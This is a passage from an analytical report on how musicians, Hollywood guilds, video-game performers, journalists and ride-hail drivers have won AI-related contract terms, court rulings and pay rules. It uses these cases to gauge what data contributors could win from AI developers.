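The earlier model shows why compulsory bargaining can fail like this. Ten of the 100 contributors could get a fee of 2.57, half of the 5.13 that the developer would lose without them. An arbitrator might raise the fee to 4, and the developer would pay. If the arbitrator awarded 8, the developer would do better to drop the ten contributors and lose 5.13. As long as the buyer can stop using the material, a regulator can therefore push the price no higher than what the material is worth to the buyer.

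Italy tried to make it harder for a platform to use its power during the talks. If a publisher and a platform can't agree, the communications regulator, AGCOM, sets fair compensation. The platform may not make the publisher's articles less visible in search results while they negotiate, and it must hand over the data needed to calculate the payment. Meta challenged the system, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case (C-797/23) on 12 May 2026.

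The court decided that EU law may allow the Italian system on two conditions, which Rosati (2026) explains in *Italian transposition of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law*. First, publishers must keep the right to refuse, so a country can't replace it with only a right to payment. Second, a service owes compensation only if it uses the articles itself. A service that neither uses them nor intends to is also exempt from the other duties. Meta could therefore leave the Italian news market as it left the Canadian one. It may also be able to argue that its users, rather than Meta, use the articles they post.

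Rosati concludes that proposals to let developers train without consent, in return for payment, have no legal foundation. This goes a little too far, because the text and data mining exception already permits some training without consent or payment. Her argument is stronger against a national licence that would override a publisher's reservation. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the court told member states they may put a price on publishers' property right but may not turn it into a liability rule. American courts came close to imposing a liability rule on ASCAP and BMI.

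A regulator could apply the Italian method to chatbots that look up news. It would work less well for pre-training, because Meta had to take news off its Canadian sites to avoid bargaining, whereas a developer could refuse to bargain and still keep its trained model.

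## Creative-sector strikes and the AI terms they won

Musicians, writers and actors have forced much larger companies to accept terms by striking, without a regulator's help. Several of these strikes were about machines that could replace the workers, so they test fairly directly what creative workers can win when facing that threat.

### The recording ban of 1942–44

On 1 August 1942, the members of the American Federation of Musicians stopped making records, less than a year after ASCAP's songs returned to the big radio networks. The union represented nearly all professional instrumentalists in the United States. Its president, James Petrillo, argued that musicians who made records were putting themselves out of work, because bars were replacing bands with jukeboxes and radio stations were replacing live players with records.

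The musicians could hold out for a long time because they kept playing concerts, dances and live radio, and most of them earned little from recording. The record companies could hold out too, because they had recorded as much as they could in the weeks before the ban and they reissued old records. Frank Sinatra's 1939 recording of "All or Nothing at All" with Harry James's band became a hit only after Columbia reissued it in 1943. Most singers didn't belong to the union, so the companies also recorded them with choirs in place of bands.

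Decca settled in September 1943. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until 11 November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began. The companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to several cents on expensive ones. At the lowest rate, a record that sold a million copies raised $2,500. The money went into a union fund that hired musicians to give free concerts.

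The fund helped musicians who had never made a record, which an ordinary royalty wouldn't have done. But the agreement didn't limit how many records the companies made or where anybody played them, so recording kept growing. The bars and radio stations that had stopped hiring bands weren't parties to the agreement. The union had struck the record companies because they still needed musicians for each new record. Its fund then grew with sales of the records that were replacing live players, which gave the union a mixed motive. A revenue share would give data contributors the same mixed motive.

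In 1947 Congress barred employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. The musicians stopped recording again for most of 1948 to get a new fund run by an independent trustee.

### Why the 2023 strikes stopped Hollywood

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days from 2 May 2023, and SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days from 14 July. The strikes overlapped by 75 days and together shut down the industry for 191 days, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. Rutgers' *How Labor Movements May Help Rebalance Power in the Technology Sector* reports that SAG-AFTRA valued its own gains at more than $1 billion.

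Both unions cover a very large share of scripted work for the major American studios. A studio that has signed a union's contract must apply it to everyone it hires for covered work, and SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to act for producers that haven't signed. The studios negotiate jointly through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which makes it easier for each studio to accept a higher cost because its main competitors will pay it too.

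The strikes also stopped production. Late-night shows went off the air immediately, but studios could keep filming finished scripts until the actors walked out. Even then, pressure on the studios built slowly because they still had old films and series to sell. In July, Netflix raised its free cash flow forecast for the year by $1.5 billion, partly because it was spending less on production. The studios needed a deal mainly because their release schedules were emptying. A data strike would put even less pressure on a developer, because the developer could keep selling its finished model.

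### The AI clauses of 2023

The writers initially demanded that studios not use AI to write or rewrite scripts, treat its output as source material, or train it on members' scripts. The studios rejected all three demands and offered an annual meeting to discuss technology.

The writers came out of the strike with much of what they wanted on the first two demands, through the rules on credit, pay and compulsory AI use described at the start. They also won a requirement that companies tell writers if any material they are given came from AI, and that companies meet the guild at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how they use the technology.

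The WGA did not win a ban on AI training. It reserves the right to assert that the contract or other law prohibits such training (WGA, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). DLA Piper (2023) listed this among the key terms as an ability to challenge such use, but it is better described as an agreement to disagree, since the studios conceded nothing.

The actors won the right to consent to, and be paid for, digital replicas, which are AI copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. A producer that uses one must pay the performer for the days she would have needed to work in person, at her daily rate or the minimum rate, whichever is higher, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas*, the employer owns the replica but needs the performer's consent to use it in another project, and in most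 cases has to pay her again.

SAG-AFTRA won every member the right to refuse a digital replica, but that right protects a performer less when she is looking for work. The union's *A.I. Consent* (2024) told members that a producer may refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. A star probably has enough bargaining power to refuse and still get the part, but a background actor probably doesn't.

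The Directors Guild settled in June 2023 without a strike. It was the first Hollywood union to win contract language on AI, according to TheWrap's *Directors Guild Begins Final Stage of 2026 Hollywood Labor Contract Cycle*. The contract barred studios from using generative AI for creative elements "without consultation", and some members objected to those two words, according to TheWrap's *2 Words in the New DGA Contract Have Some Members Worried*. The wording still allows a studio to consult a director and then overrule her.

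### The video-game strike

SAG-AFTRA's strike against major video-game companies, mainly over AI, lasted 320 days, from 26 July 2024 to 11 June 2025. That was almost three times as long as the film and television strike.

The union had much less power in video games. Performers supply characters' voices and movements, which are a small part of the work on most games. Companies could hire non-union actors or record abroad, and many games already in production were exempt. The strike caused delays and some recasting but did not shut the industry down.

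One dispute was over old recordings. SAG-AFTRA (2025) set out both sides' proposals in March, and the union's would have covered new AI uses of a performance regardless of when the actor gave it. Without such a rule, a company with a large archive of voices could build replicas from it without needing anyone's permission. Data contributors have the same problem with work that developers have already copied.

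The final agreement required consent, disclosure and payment for replicas, and let performers suspend their consent during a strike. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the agreement also recognises replicas that a company makes from non-union material or by prompting a generative system with a performer's name. Companies don't need the same consent to use standard development tools.

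### The writers' notice of training licences

The film and television contracts came up for renegotiation in 2026, and all three guilds settled without striking. The studios' top priority was a longer period of labour peace, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*, and they got four-year terms in place of the usual three. The memory of the 2023 strikes probably helped the unions, since they could offer labour peace in exchange for concessions.

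The writers' new AI clause, as published by the WGA (2026), requires a company to give the guild written notice if it licenses a "non-affiliated third party", for compensation, to train a "public-facing commercially available" generative AI system on members' work to create new outputs. The table applies this wording to five cases.

| How a script reaches a model | Must the studio notify the guild? |
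|---|---|
| A studio sells a licence to OpenAI for a public video generator | Yes |
| Amazon's film studio lets Amazon train its own model | No, because the two are affiliated |
| An outside firm builds a model for one studio's internal use | No, because the model is not public-facing |
| A studio gives a developer access and receives nothing for it | No, because there is no compensation |
| A developer copies scripts or subtitles from the web | No, because there is no licence |

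The studio Lionsgate provided a real example of the third case in 2024, when it arranged for the AI company Runway to build a model from its film library for the studio's own use. The last case is probably the most common way for writers' work to reach a frontier model. The guild can do little about it directly because studios usually own the copyright in scripts. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon's studio, asking them to stop the "AI theft" of writers' work.

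The clause sets no deadline, so a studio could sign a licence first and notify the guild afterwards. The guild may then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", subject to confidentiality agreements. The studio has to attend, but it doesn't have to pay. The guild's web page describes the clause as written notice "including any remuneration for writers", but in the contract remuneration is only a subject for the meeting.

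No studio is publicly known to have given such a notice. The guild's page, updated on 13 November 2026, mentions none. Studios may have had nothing to report. They told the directors that licensing to AI companies was not yet a tangible source of revenue, according to TheWrap, and a planned partnership between Disney and OpenAI fell apart after OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora. A studio could also have given notice without either side announcing it.

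Money for health care dominated the deal. The WGA projects at least $321 million in additional contributions to its health fund over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. RedShark News suggests that the writers gave up stronger AI terms to get it. This is hard to prove because nobody outside the talks knows what the studios would have offered otherwise. But it fits the earlier bargaining model, since writers probably cared more about a health fund close to insolvency than about limits on AI. The WGA (2026) announced that members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456.

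The guild's eastern branch has since partnered with Cloak, whose software scrambles a script so that most AI models can't read it but people can, according to Phillips (2026), in *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company*. If it works, the software protects unpublished scripts. Members get it free, and non-members pay an extra $10 when they register a script.

### The actors' test for synthetic performers

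A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks like a real person but isn't recognisable as any particular one. The best known is Tilly Norwood. Such a character doesn't copy any one actor, so no individual actor can refuse consent, and only a collective agreement can restrict its use.

The 2023 contract already required producers to notify the union and bargain if they wanted to use a synthetic performer. Before the 2026 talks, people expected the union to seek a fee, which the industry called the "Tilly Tax", equal to what an actor would have earned in the role. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the studios refused because they regarded synthetic performers as still hypothetical.

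The union instead got a test for using synthetics. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" and adds value beyond what a digital replica of a real actor could provide. The comparison with a replica narrows the exception considerably. A producer can't justify a synthetic just by showing that a stunt is too dangerous, because a replica could perform it, and the actor it depicts would have a right to consent and to be paid.

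If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that are not necessarily limited to an actor's pay. Suppose an actor would cost $10,000 and a synthetic performer $1,000. The proposed fee would have eliminated the $9,000 saving. Damages would have to be $18,000 to have the same effect on a producer who expects to lose half of all arbitrations, and the contract allows an award that high but doesn't guarantee it. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and that delay could deter a producer more than the damages.

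The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty itself deters producers, which is plausible while they are cautious, but it could just as easily hurt the union if the first arbitrator reads the phrase loosely. The union also can't strike over AI until 2030. RedShark News reports that 91.4 per cent of voters approved the contract on a turnout of 19.3 per cent, so about 18 per cent of eligible members voted for it.

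Several smaller terms deal with replicas:

- For films and series that start shooting from July 2027, a producer needs a performer's consent to dub her into another language with a replica. The old contract allowed this without asking her.
- If a producer uses a replica that it did not create, it must pay at least the daily minimum, and the performer earns residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would.
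- During a strike, a producer may not use a replica where it needs consent and the performer could refuse to work.

The strike clause protects the union's future bargaining power. Actors can stop production only if studios have no substitute for them, and a library of replicas would be a very good one. Data contributors would need a similar promise that a developer won't replace them with synthetic data imitating their work, and no developer is publicly known to have made such a promise.

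On training, the actors got the same notice as the writers, with the same exceptions and the same "remuneration, if any".

### What directors control

News reports said the directors had won control over AI-generated footage. The DGA's guide for television directors, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), says "footage is footage," meaning that the director acts as director whether a camera or a computer makes the images. It also says an employer can't use generative AI in a picture's creative elements without consulting the director. Directors therefore keep their usual authority over the footage, but the guide doesn't give them a veto over the use of AI.

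The studios also renewed their 2023 commitment that a person must do directors' work. They must tell a director during hiring talks whether and how they plan to use AI, and they will pay for a new training programme. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by the employer-side law firm Jackson Lewis, adds that the agreement requires some transparency about licensing directors' work for AI training. The studios refused to share revenue from public-facing AI models because, as they had told the actors, they did not want to negotiate over hypothetical deals.

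### Newsrooms that removed an AI tool

Journalists' unions have written AI terms into many more contracts. The NewsGuild's president told Axios that between 85 and 90 of the union's contracts have explicit AI provisions (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*).

Its members at Politico have enforced their contract's AI terms, which required 60 days' notice of new technology that would materially affect their jobs and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published AI-written live summaries of political events and later gave subscribers a tool that generated policy reports, and both produced errors. The union took the company to arbitration and won in late 2025. Axios reports that management dismantled the tools.

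The union enforced this limit on use against a product already in service, but the limit covered only one employer. The AI company behind such a tool can still sell it to other publishers, most of which have no such clause. Unions represent only 11.2 per cent of American workers, and 4.4 per cent of those in computer occupations.

The union's contract at ZeniMax, a video-game company that Microsoft owns, states that AI should support workers and not replace them. The company must notify the union and negotiate before it introduces new AI tools. Because Microsoft develops AI, this is about as close as any of these contracts comes to binding an AI developer, but it covers how the studio treats its staff and doesn't limit which models Microsoft trains.

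American labour law helps explain that boundary. Employers must bargain over pay and working conditions, but they can usually refuse to discuss what products to make, and a union may not strike to make them discuss it. The Rutgers article describes research by Emma May and Britt Paris, who found that AI's unclear legal status as a subject of bargaining constrains unions. They want the law to treat AI more broadly as a "permissive" subject, which the two sides may discuss if both agree to. A union would gain more if AI became a mandatory subject, which an employer can't refuse to discuss.

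The table sorts the main terms by kind of concession.

| Agreement | Payment | Notice | Consent | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians, 1943–44 | Royalty into a concert fund | None | None | None |
| Writers, 2023 | AI text can't reduce pay or credit | AI material in assignments; regular meetings | None | No compulsory use of AI |
| Actors, 2023 | Daily rate for replicas | Synthetic performers | Replicas | None |
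| Video-game performers, 2025 | Pay for replicas | Use of replicas | Replicas, with a right to suspend it in a strike | None |
| Writers, 2026 | None for training | Paid training licences | None | 2023 terms renewed |
| Actors, 2026 | Minimum rate for outside replicas | Paid training licences | Dubbing by replica | Synthetic performers; replicas during strikes |
| Directors, 2026 | Employer-funded training programme | AI plans before hiring; training licences | None | A person must do directors' work |
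| Politico journalists | None | 60 days before new technology | None | Human oversight of AI |

Every limit in the last column restricts what an employer does with AI. None restricts what a developer trains or releases.

### How far a term can travel

The AMPTP's *2026 DGA MOA* (2026) lists hundreds of signatory companies, including Amazon Studios and Apple Studios as film producers, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A contract generally binds only the parties to it, so the guilds' terms can apply to an AI developer only if a studio passes them on.

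When a producer sells a film, the Hollywood guilds can already require the distributor to sign an "assumption agreement", a promise to take over residual payments. The actors' 2026 contract treats digital replicas similarly. A producer that transfers a replica stays responsible for how the new owner uses it, unless the new owner agrees in writing to follow the union's rules and accept arbitration, and the union approves the new owner's finances.

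A guild could ask for the same arrangement in training licences. The studio would license scripts only to developers that accepted certain terms, such as payment to writers or a ban on imitating a named writer's style. The guild could enforce these terms directly against the developer, without relying on the studio to sue a customer. The 2026 contracts contain nothing like this for training.

The licence would also have to be worth more to the developer than the guild's terms would cost it. Suppose a studio's scripts are worth 20 to a developer and the two sides split that gain evenly, so the studio gets a fee of 10. If the guild's terms cost the developer 5, the fee falls to 7.5, and the studio bears half the cost of terms meant to benefit its writers. If the terms cost more than 20, the developer trains on something else. Film libraries may be worth a lot to a company building a video generator,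 but scripts are a small part of what a general chatbot learns from. A guild could therefore hope to secure a modest payment or a rule about imitation through the licence, but could hardly expect a restriction on releasing a frontier model.

American law further limits this route by barring most agreements in which an employer promises a union not to do business with another company. Courts do allow clauses that preserve the members' own work, so a rule against using scripts to replace the people who wrote them might qualify, but a rule that studios may license only to developers that stay out of surveillance almost certainly wouldn't.

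A dispute over the game *Fortnite* shows how a union can end up in conflict with an AI developer's customer rather than the developer. In May 2025 the game introduced a Darth Vader who talked to players in an AI version of the late James Earl Jones's voice, with his family's permission. Google supplied the language model and ElevenLabs the voice technology. SAG-AFTRA filed a labour complaint against a subsidiary of Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, accusing it of replacing union work without bargaining. The union had no such claim against Google or ElevenLabs, because neither employed the actors who would otherwise have done the work.

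In 2024 SAG-AFTRA reached agreements directly with Replica Studios, Narrativ and Ethovox, three small AI companies that work with synthetic voices. Ethovox planned to train a voice model on new recordings by union members, and agreed to pay them for the sessions and share revenue. These companies needed actors to cooperate, and probably also wanted the union's approval as a selling point. A frontier developer with a large archive of recorded speech has less need for either.

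OpenAI has nevertheless given way to performers once. After it launched Sora 2 in September 2025, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. He complained to SAG-AFTRA, and three weeks after the launch OpenAI issued a joint statement with him, the union and several talent agencies. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened the safeguards that require people to opt in before Sora can copy their voice or likeness. The complaint thus led a frontier developer to change a product it had already released. But the statement was not a collective agreement, and it gave the union no right to arbitrate if OpenAI reversed the change. The pressure on OpenAI came from Cranston's fame, bad publicity and the threat of legislation, and the company could meet the demand by blocking certain outputs, without retraining the model.

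## Gig-worker organising: the closest labour precedent

Ride-hail drivers and food couriers have been organising for about ten years. They are more comparable to annotators than Bryan Cranston is, because few annotators could attract the publicity that helped him.

Human Rights Watch describes conditions that drivers share with people who label data. Platforms often treat both as self-employed, while software sets their pay, assigns their tasks, monitors their ratings and can suspend their accounts. A company can usually replace any one of them quickly.

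A city's drivers are much harder to replace all at once than annotators are. A passenger in New York needs a driver who is already nearby, and nobody can make up a missed trip the next day. A vendor can send a labelling task to another country or leave it until a strike ends. Drivers also meet each other at airports and outside restaurants, which helps them organise. Driverless cars may eventually remove some of these advantages, but so far drivers have had a better chance than annotators of winning concessions by refusing to work.

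### Strikes and log-offs

Platform workers strike by logging off the app together, so that the platform has no one to send. Few studies measure how this affects service or pay, though individual cases give some idea.

In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, raised their own fares by turning off their apps a minute or two before a flight landed. The software registered a shortage and raised the price, and the drivers logged back in to accept the higher fares. The tactic needed only the drivers in one car park because passengers wanted to leave immediately. Annotators have no obvious equivalent, since a vendor can wait for its labels.

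Deliveroo couriers in London struck for about a week in August 2016 over a plan to replace their pay of £7 an hour plus £1 a delivery with £3.75 a delivery and nothing for waiting. A courier who made two deliveries an hour would have earned £7.50 instead of £9, and would have needed to make at least three to earn more than before. Deliveroo let existing couriers keep the old terms but later paid new ones by the delivery, and because couriers leave the job quickly, the concession didn't last long.

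Most protests are small. WageIndicator's *Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest*, which draws mainly on news reports, has identified almost 2,000 protests since January 2017. The researchers behind the index analysed the 1,271 they had found by July 2020, all by drivers and couriers. These countries had the most:

| Country | Protests, January 2017 to July 2020 |
|---|---|
| United States | 189 |
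| China | 160 |
| India | 118 |
| United Kingdom | 117 |
| Argentina | 114 |
| Spain | 86 |
| France | 68 |
| Mexico | 62 |

The counts partly reflect how freely each country's press reports on labour unrest. They also leave out online work such as annotation, where protests are harder for journalists to see.

Pay was an issue in 64 per cent of the protests. Informal groups of workers took part in about 80 per cent and unions in 31 per cent, so drivers evidently don't need a union to start a protest. But of the protests whose length was known, 84 per cent ended within a day. Fewer than 5 per cent of the events involved setting up something permanent, such as a union, a works council or a signed agreement with a platform.

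### Uber v. Aslam and the deal with GMB

British drivers won more in court. British law recognises a category of "worker", between employee and self-employed, that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday. Yaseen Aslam, James Farrar and other London drivers argued that they belonged in it, and an employment tribunal agreed in 2016. Uber appealed all the way to the Supreme Court and lost in February 2021.

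The judges looked past the written contract to how Uber controlled the work. Uber set the fares, penalised drivers who turned down too many trips, and used passengers' ratings to decide which drivers could stay on the app. An annotator whose vendor sets her rates and scores her answers could make a similar argument.

The court held that drivers were working whenever they were logged in, in their licensed area and willing to take trips. But according to Computer Weekly's *Uber signs collective bargaining agreement with GMB*, Uber announced that it would pay the minimum wage only for time assigned to a trip. At the £8.91 minimum that applied from April 2021, a driver who worked ten hours by the court's definition, but was assigned to trips for only six, would have been guaranteed about £53 after expenses instead of £89.

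In May 2021 Uber recognised GMB, a large general union. Uber had never recognised a drivers' union anywhere before. GMB put the number of drivers at 70,000. The agreement let the union negotiate over matters such as pensions and safety, but it could only give its opinion on earnings. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), which Aslam and Farrar had founded, refused to sign a similar deal while Uber wasn't paying for waiting time.

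GMB eventually got a say on pay. Morning Star's *Thousands of Uber drivers get pay rise after union negotiations* reported a deal that linked drivers' earnings to fare rises. The talks with GMB had gained momentum after the Supreme Court ruling, which probably helped the union get both agreements.

Drivers can't count on winning such cases elsewhere. In January 2026, according to Eurofound (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected a Dutch union's argument that Uber drivers in general were employees. A lower court had accepted that argument. Some drivers had sided with Uber.

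### New York's minimum pay rule

New York City set minimum pay for drivers without deciding whether they were employees. Drivers' organisations had campaigned for a pay floor, and the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) introduced one in early 2019. The floor was equivalent to $27.86 an hour, or $17.22 after expenses, and the TLC predicted that 96 per cent of drivers would gain, by almost $10,000 a year (NYC TLC, 2018).

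The rule sets a minimum for each trip:

minimum pay = (miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) / utilisation rate

The utilisation rate is the share of drivers' working time that they spend with passengers. The formula divides the per-mile and per-minute rates by it so that drivers are also paid for the time they spend waiting or driving to the next passenger. The original rates were 63.1 cents a mile and 28.7 cents a minute, with utilisation at 58 per cent, so a 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles paid at least $23.00. If drivers had been busy only half the time, the minimum would have been $26.69.

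Lyft challenged the formula in court and lost (NYC TLC, 2025). The NYC Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, later credited the law with raising pay significantly without increasing prices or waits enough to discourage customers. By 2025 the minimum pay for the same trip was $29.07, 26 per cent more than in 2019, according to the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi (2025). American consumer prices rose by about as much, so the increases after 2019 mostly preserved the original gain.

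Uber and Lyft could also reduce what they owed by letting fewer drivers work. In 2024 both companies began locking drivers out of their apps when demand was low. With fewer drivers waiting, utilisation rose, which would have lowered the next year's minimum (West Hawaii Today, 2024). At a utilisation rate of 65 per cent, the trip in the example would have paid $20.53 under the 2019 formula, without the extra $2.47 that drivers received for waiting.

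Uber said that drivers had earned more on average and done more trips than in the same period a year earlier. Lyft said it had started lockouts only after Uber did, and blamed the city's complicated formula. Uber's figures could be right and still leave out much of the harm, because a driver locked out halfway through a shift loses money even if the average driver earns more.

In June 2025 New York City restricted lockouts and raised drivers' minimum pay by 5 per cent. It had first proposed 6.1 per cent but settled for less after pressure from Uber and Lyft, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* reported that many of the city's 81,000 app-based drivers cared more about the limits on lockouts than about the raise.

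A minimum rate for annotators would have the same weakness, because a vendor could pay it and hand out fewer tasks. New York could at least tighten its rule, since Uber can't serve the city's passengers from anywhere else.

### Proposition 22

California tried to make platforms employ their drivers. A state law that took effect in January 2020 presumed that workers were employees unless a company could show otherwise. When a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply that August, both threatened to suspend rides in the state, and an appeal court put the order on hold.

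The companies then took the question to voters. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other platforms spent more than $200 million promoting Proposition 22, which kept app-based drivers as independent contractors. Their opponents, mostly unions, spent about a tenth as much. The measure passed in November 2020 with nearly 59 per cent of the vote, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

Proposition 22 guaranteed drivers 120 per cent of the minimum wage, plus a payment for mileage, but only for the time between accepting a trip and finishing it. A driver who spent 60 per cent of her logged-in time on trips was therefore guaranteed only 72 per cent of the minimum wage for each hour online, before the mileage payment.

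The measure also required platforms to give drivers a way to appeal deactivation. In April 2026 Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber for allegedly failing to provide one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber Bypasses California Employee Carve-Out Law, Suit Says* (2026). The group argues that Uber should therefore lose the right to treat drivers as contractors.

California's 2025 law, which gave drivers a right to bargain five years after Proposition 22, also came out of a deal with the companies. Ding and Nguyễn (2025) reported that lawmakers paired the union-backed bill with a measure sponsored by Uber and Lyft that cut the insurance the companies had to carry.

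Annotators would probably be easier to defeat in a referendum than Uber drivers were, because most voters have never met an annotator. Uber had to persuade people who knew some drivers and used the service every week.

### What drivers learned about the software

Some drivers have asked courts to make ride-hail companies explain the software that manages their work. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that ADCU supported, two brought against Uber and one against Ola. The drivers worked mostly in Britain, but both companies ran their European operations from the Netherlands.

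They relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It generally forbids decisions made solely by computer that seriously affect a person, and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

In one case, Uber had dismissed four drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said its software had flagged them and two employees had then reviewed each case. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court wasn't convinced that the employees had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth before dismissing him, so the court accepted that a person had been involved in that decision.

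The other two cases were about how the companies matched drivers with passengers, calculated fares and scored drivers for the risk of fraud. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that a company must disclose the factors behind an automated decision and roughly how much weight each carries. The court rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that drivers must get their personal data in a form that other software can read, so a PDF isn't enough. That would make it easier for a drivers' organisation to combine members' records.

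Metikoš calls the rulings a partial victory because the right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. A company may be able to avoid explaining its decisions by giving an employee a real say in each one, even if it still relies mostly on software. He prefers the view of Austria's privacy regulator, which has applied the right more broadly.

Uber sent the dismissed drivers more information about its human review instead of the explanation they had won, and argued again that the decisions hadn't been automated. In October 2023 a judge ruled that it still owed two drivers an explanation of the automated part, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. She suggested that Uber might be withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model. The penalty was growing by €4,000 a day, or about €1.5 million a year, which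 Uber could easily afford to pay to keep the information secret. Uber is not publicly known to have given the two drivers a fuller explanation.

In August 2026 the Dutch privacy authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber almost €825 million for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

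Uber said it would appeal. It claimed that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the fine is upheld, it will give Uber a strong reason to put people in charge of these decisions. But the drivers will get none of the money, and a group that helped them is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

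### Training software on drivers' data

Drivers are data contributors too, because their trips produce records that Uber can use to develop its software. In September 2026 a foundation linked to Farrar's campaign group, Worker Info Exchange, sued Uber in Amsterdam over this use of their data. Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* reports that the case covers about 241,000 drivers.

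The foundation argues that Uber had no legal basis for training algorithms on drivers' personal data. According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)*, an extract from the court summons, the foundation wants Uber to stop this training, stop setting pay and assigning trips automatically, and destroy the data it used. It also wants compensation or a share of Uber's profits.

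Economists hired by the foundation estimated that 48 per cent of drivers in their Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7 per cent lost an average of £5,337. These are preliminary estimates made for a claimant. About half the Dutch drivers did not earn less, which could be consistent with Uber's argument that its pricing raises pay on unattractive trips. Uber denies that it adjusts offers to an individual driver's behaviour.

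The economists used trip data that drivers had obtained through access requests, so the right to see data has already helped drivers prepare a lawsuit, even though Uber has resisted explaining its software. If the foundation wins, Uber may have to change how it trains its pricing system. The extract includes a demand to destroy drivers' data, but it doesn't mention deleting the models trained on that data, which could keep what they had learned. Writers face the same problem with a language model that has already been trained.

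### Agreements that give drivers a say

The first Uber collective agreement in North America covers drivers in and around Victoria, British Columbia. The union, a branch of the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), signed up more than 55 per cent of them, enough for certification without a vote under provincial labour law. Doorey (2026) describes the terms in *Here’s What’s In the First UBER Collective Agreement in North America*.

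The basic rate of C$21.90 an hour is only the legal minimum for platform workers. Like Proposition 22's guarantee, it equals 120 per cent of the general minimum wage and excludes waiting time. Drivers also get a C$250 signing bonus if they completed enough trips, and quarterly bonuses of C$75 to C$600, though Doorey isn't sure all of these payments are new.

The agreement gives drivers more control over how Uber uses software to manage them. Uber needs just cause to deactivate a driver, although the clause is awkwardly worded and may let the company give notice instead. Drivers can file a grievance over a change in their star rating that harms them, and an independent arbitrator can settle disputes. Canadian arbitrators also require a unionised employer's new rules to be reasonable, and Doorey expects this requirement to apply if Uber introduces new surveillance or AI. Drivers still have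 no vote on how the software sets fares or assigns trips.

A voluntary agreement between Uber and UFCW's national union shows why arbitration matters. Uber (2026) reported that the union had taken up 5,128 workers' cases in four years and that 1,159 of those workers had regained access to the app. That is fewer than one in four. Some of the others may have deserved to lose their accounts, but the union couldn't take their cases to binding arbitration.

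In the same announcement, Uber said it would stop counting some cancellations against couriers, such as when a restaurant is closed. This changes how couriers are rated, and Uber said they had asked for it. But Uber offered the change voluntarily and had not yet tested it, and the announcement gives the union no right to enforce it.

Spain has gone further by giving workers' representatives in any company the right to know the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The same 2021 law, which the government negotiated with unions and employers' associations, presumes that delivery couriers are employees. Deliveroo left Spain that year. Glovo kept using self-employed couriers and didn't announce a switch to employment until December 2024.

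Just Eat, which employed couriers in Spain, signed an agreement with the country's two largest unions in December 2021. The agreement provides for human supervision of algorithmic decisions and a joint committee that receives information about the algorithms. Couriers' representatives can therefore question how the software assigns work, but the company still chooses the software.

### Which gains came from bargaining

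The table sorts the main gains by who secured them.

| Gain | How workers got it | Kind of concession |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage and holiday pay for British Uber drivers | Court ruling | Payment |
| Minimum pay per trip in New York | City law and regulation | Payment |
| Later British pay deal, and bonuses in Victoria | Bargaining | Payment |
| Right to an explanation of automated dismissals | Privacy law and court rulings | Notice |
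| Information about algorithms in Spain | National law; a company agreement at Just Eat | Notice |
| Just cause and rating grievances in Victoria | Bargaining | Limits on use |
| Ban on serious decisions made solely by software | Privacy law, enforced by courts and a regulator | Limits on use |

Courts and legislatures produced the largest measurable gains in pay. GMB and the Victoria union bargained mostly over issues the law had not settled, and the law helped both of them, GMB through a Supreme Court ruling and the Victoria union through a certification procedure. Their bargaining did more for job security than for pay. But drivers' protests and campaigns helped bring about some of the laws, so the table probably understates what drivers achieved by organising.

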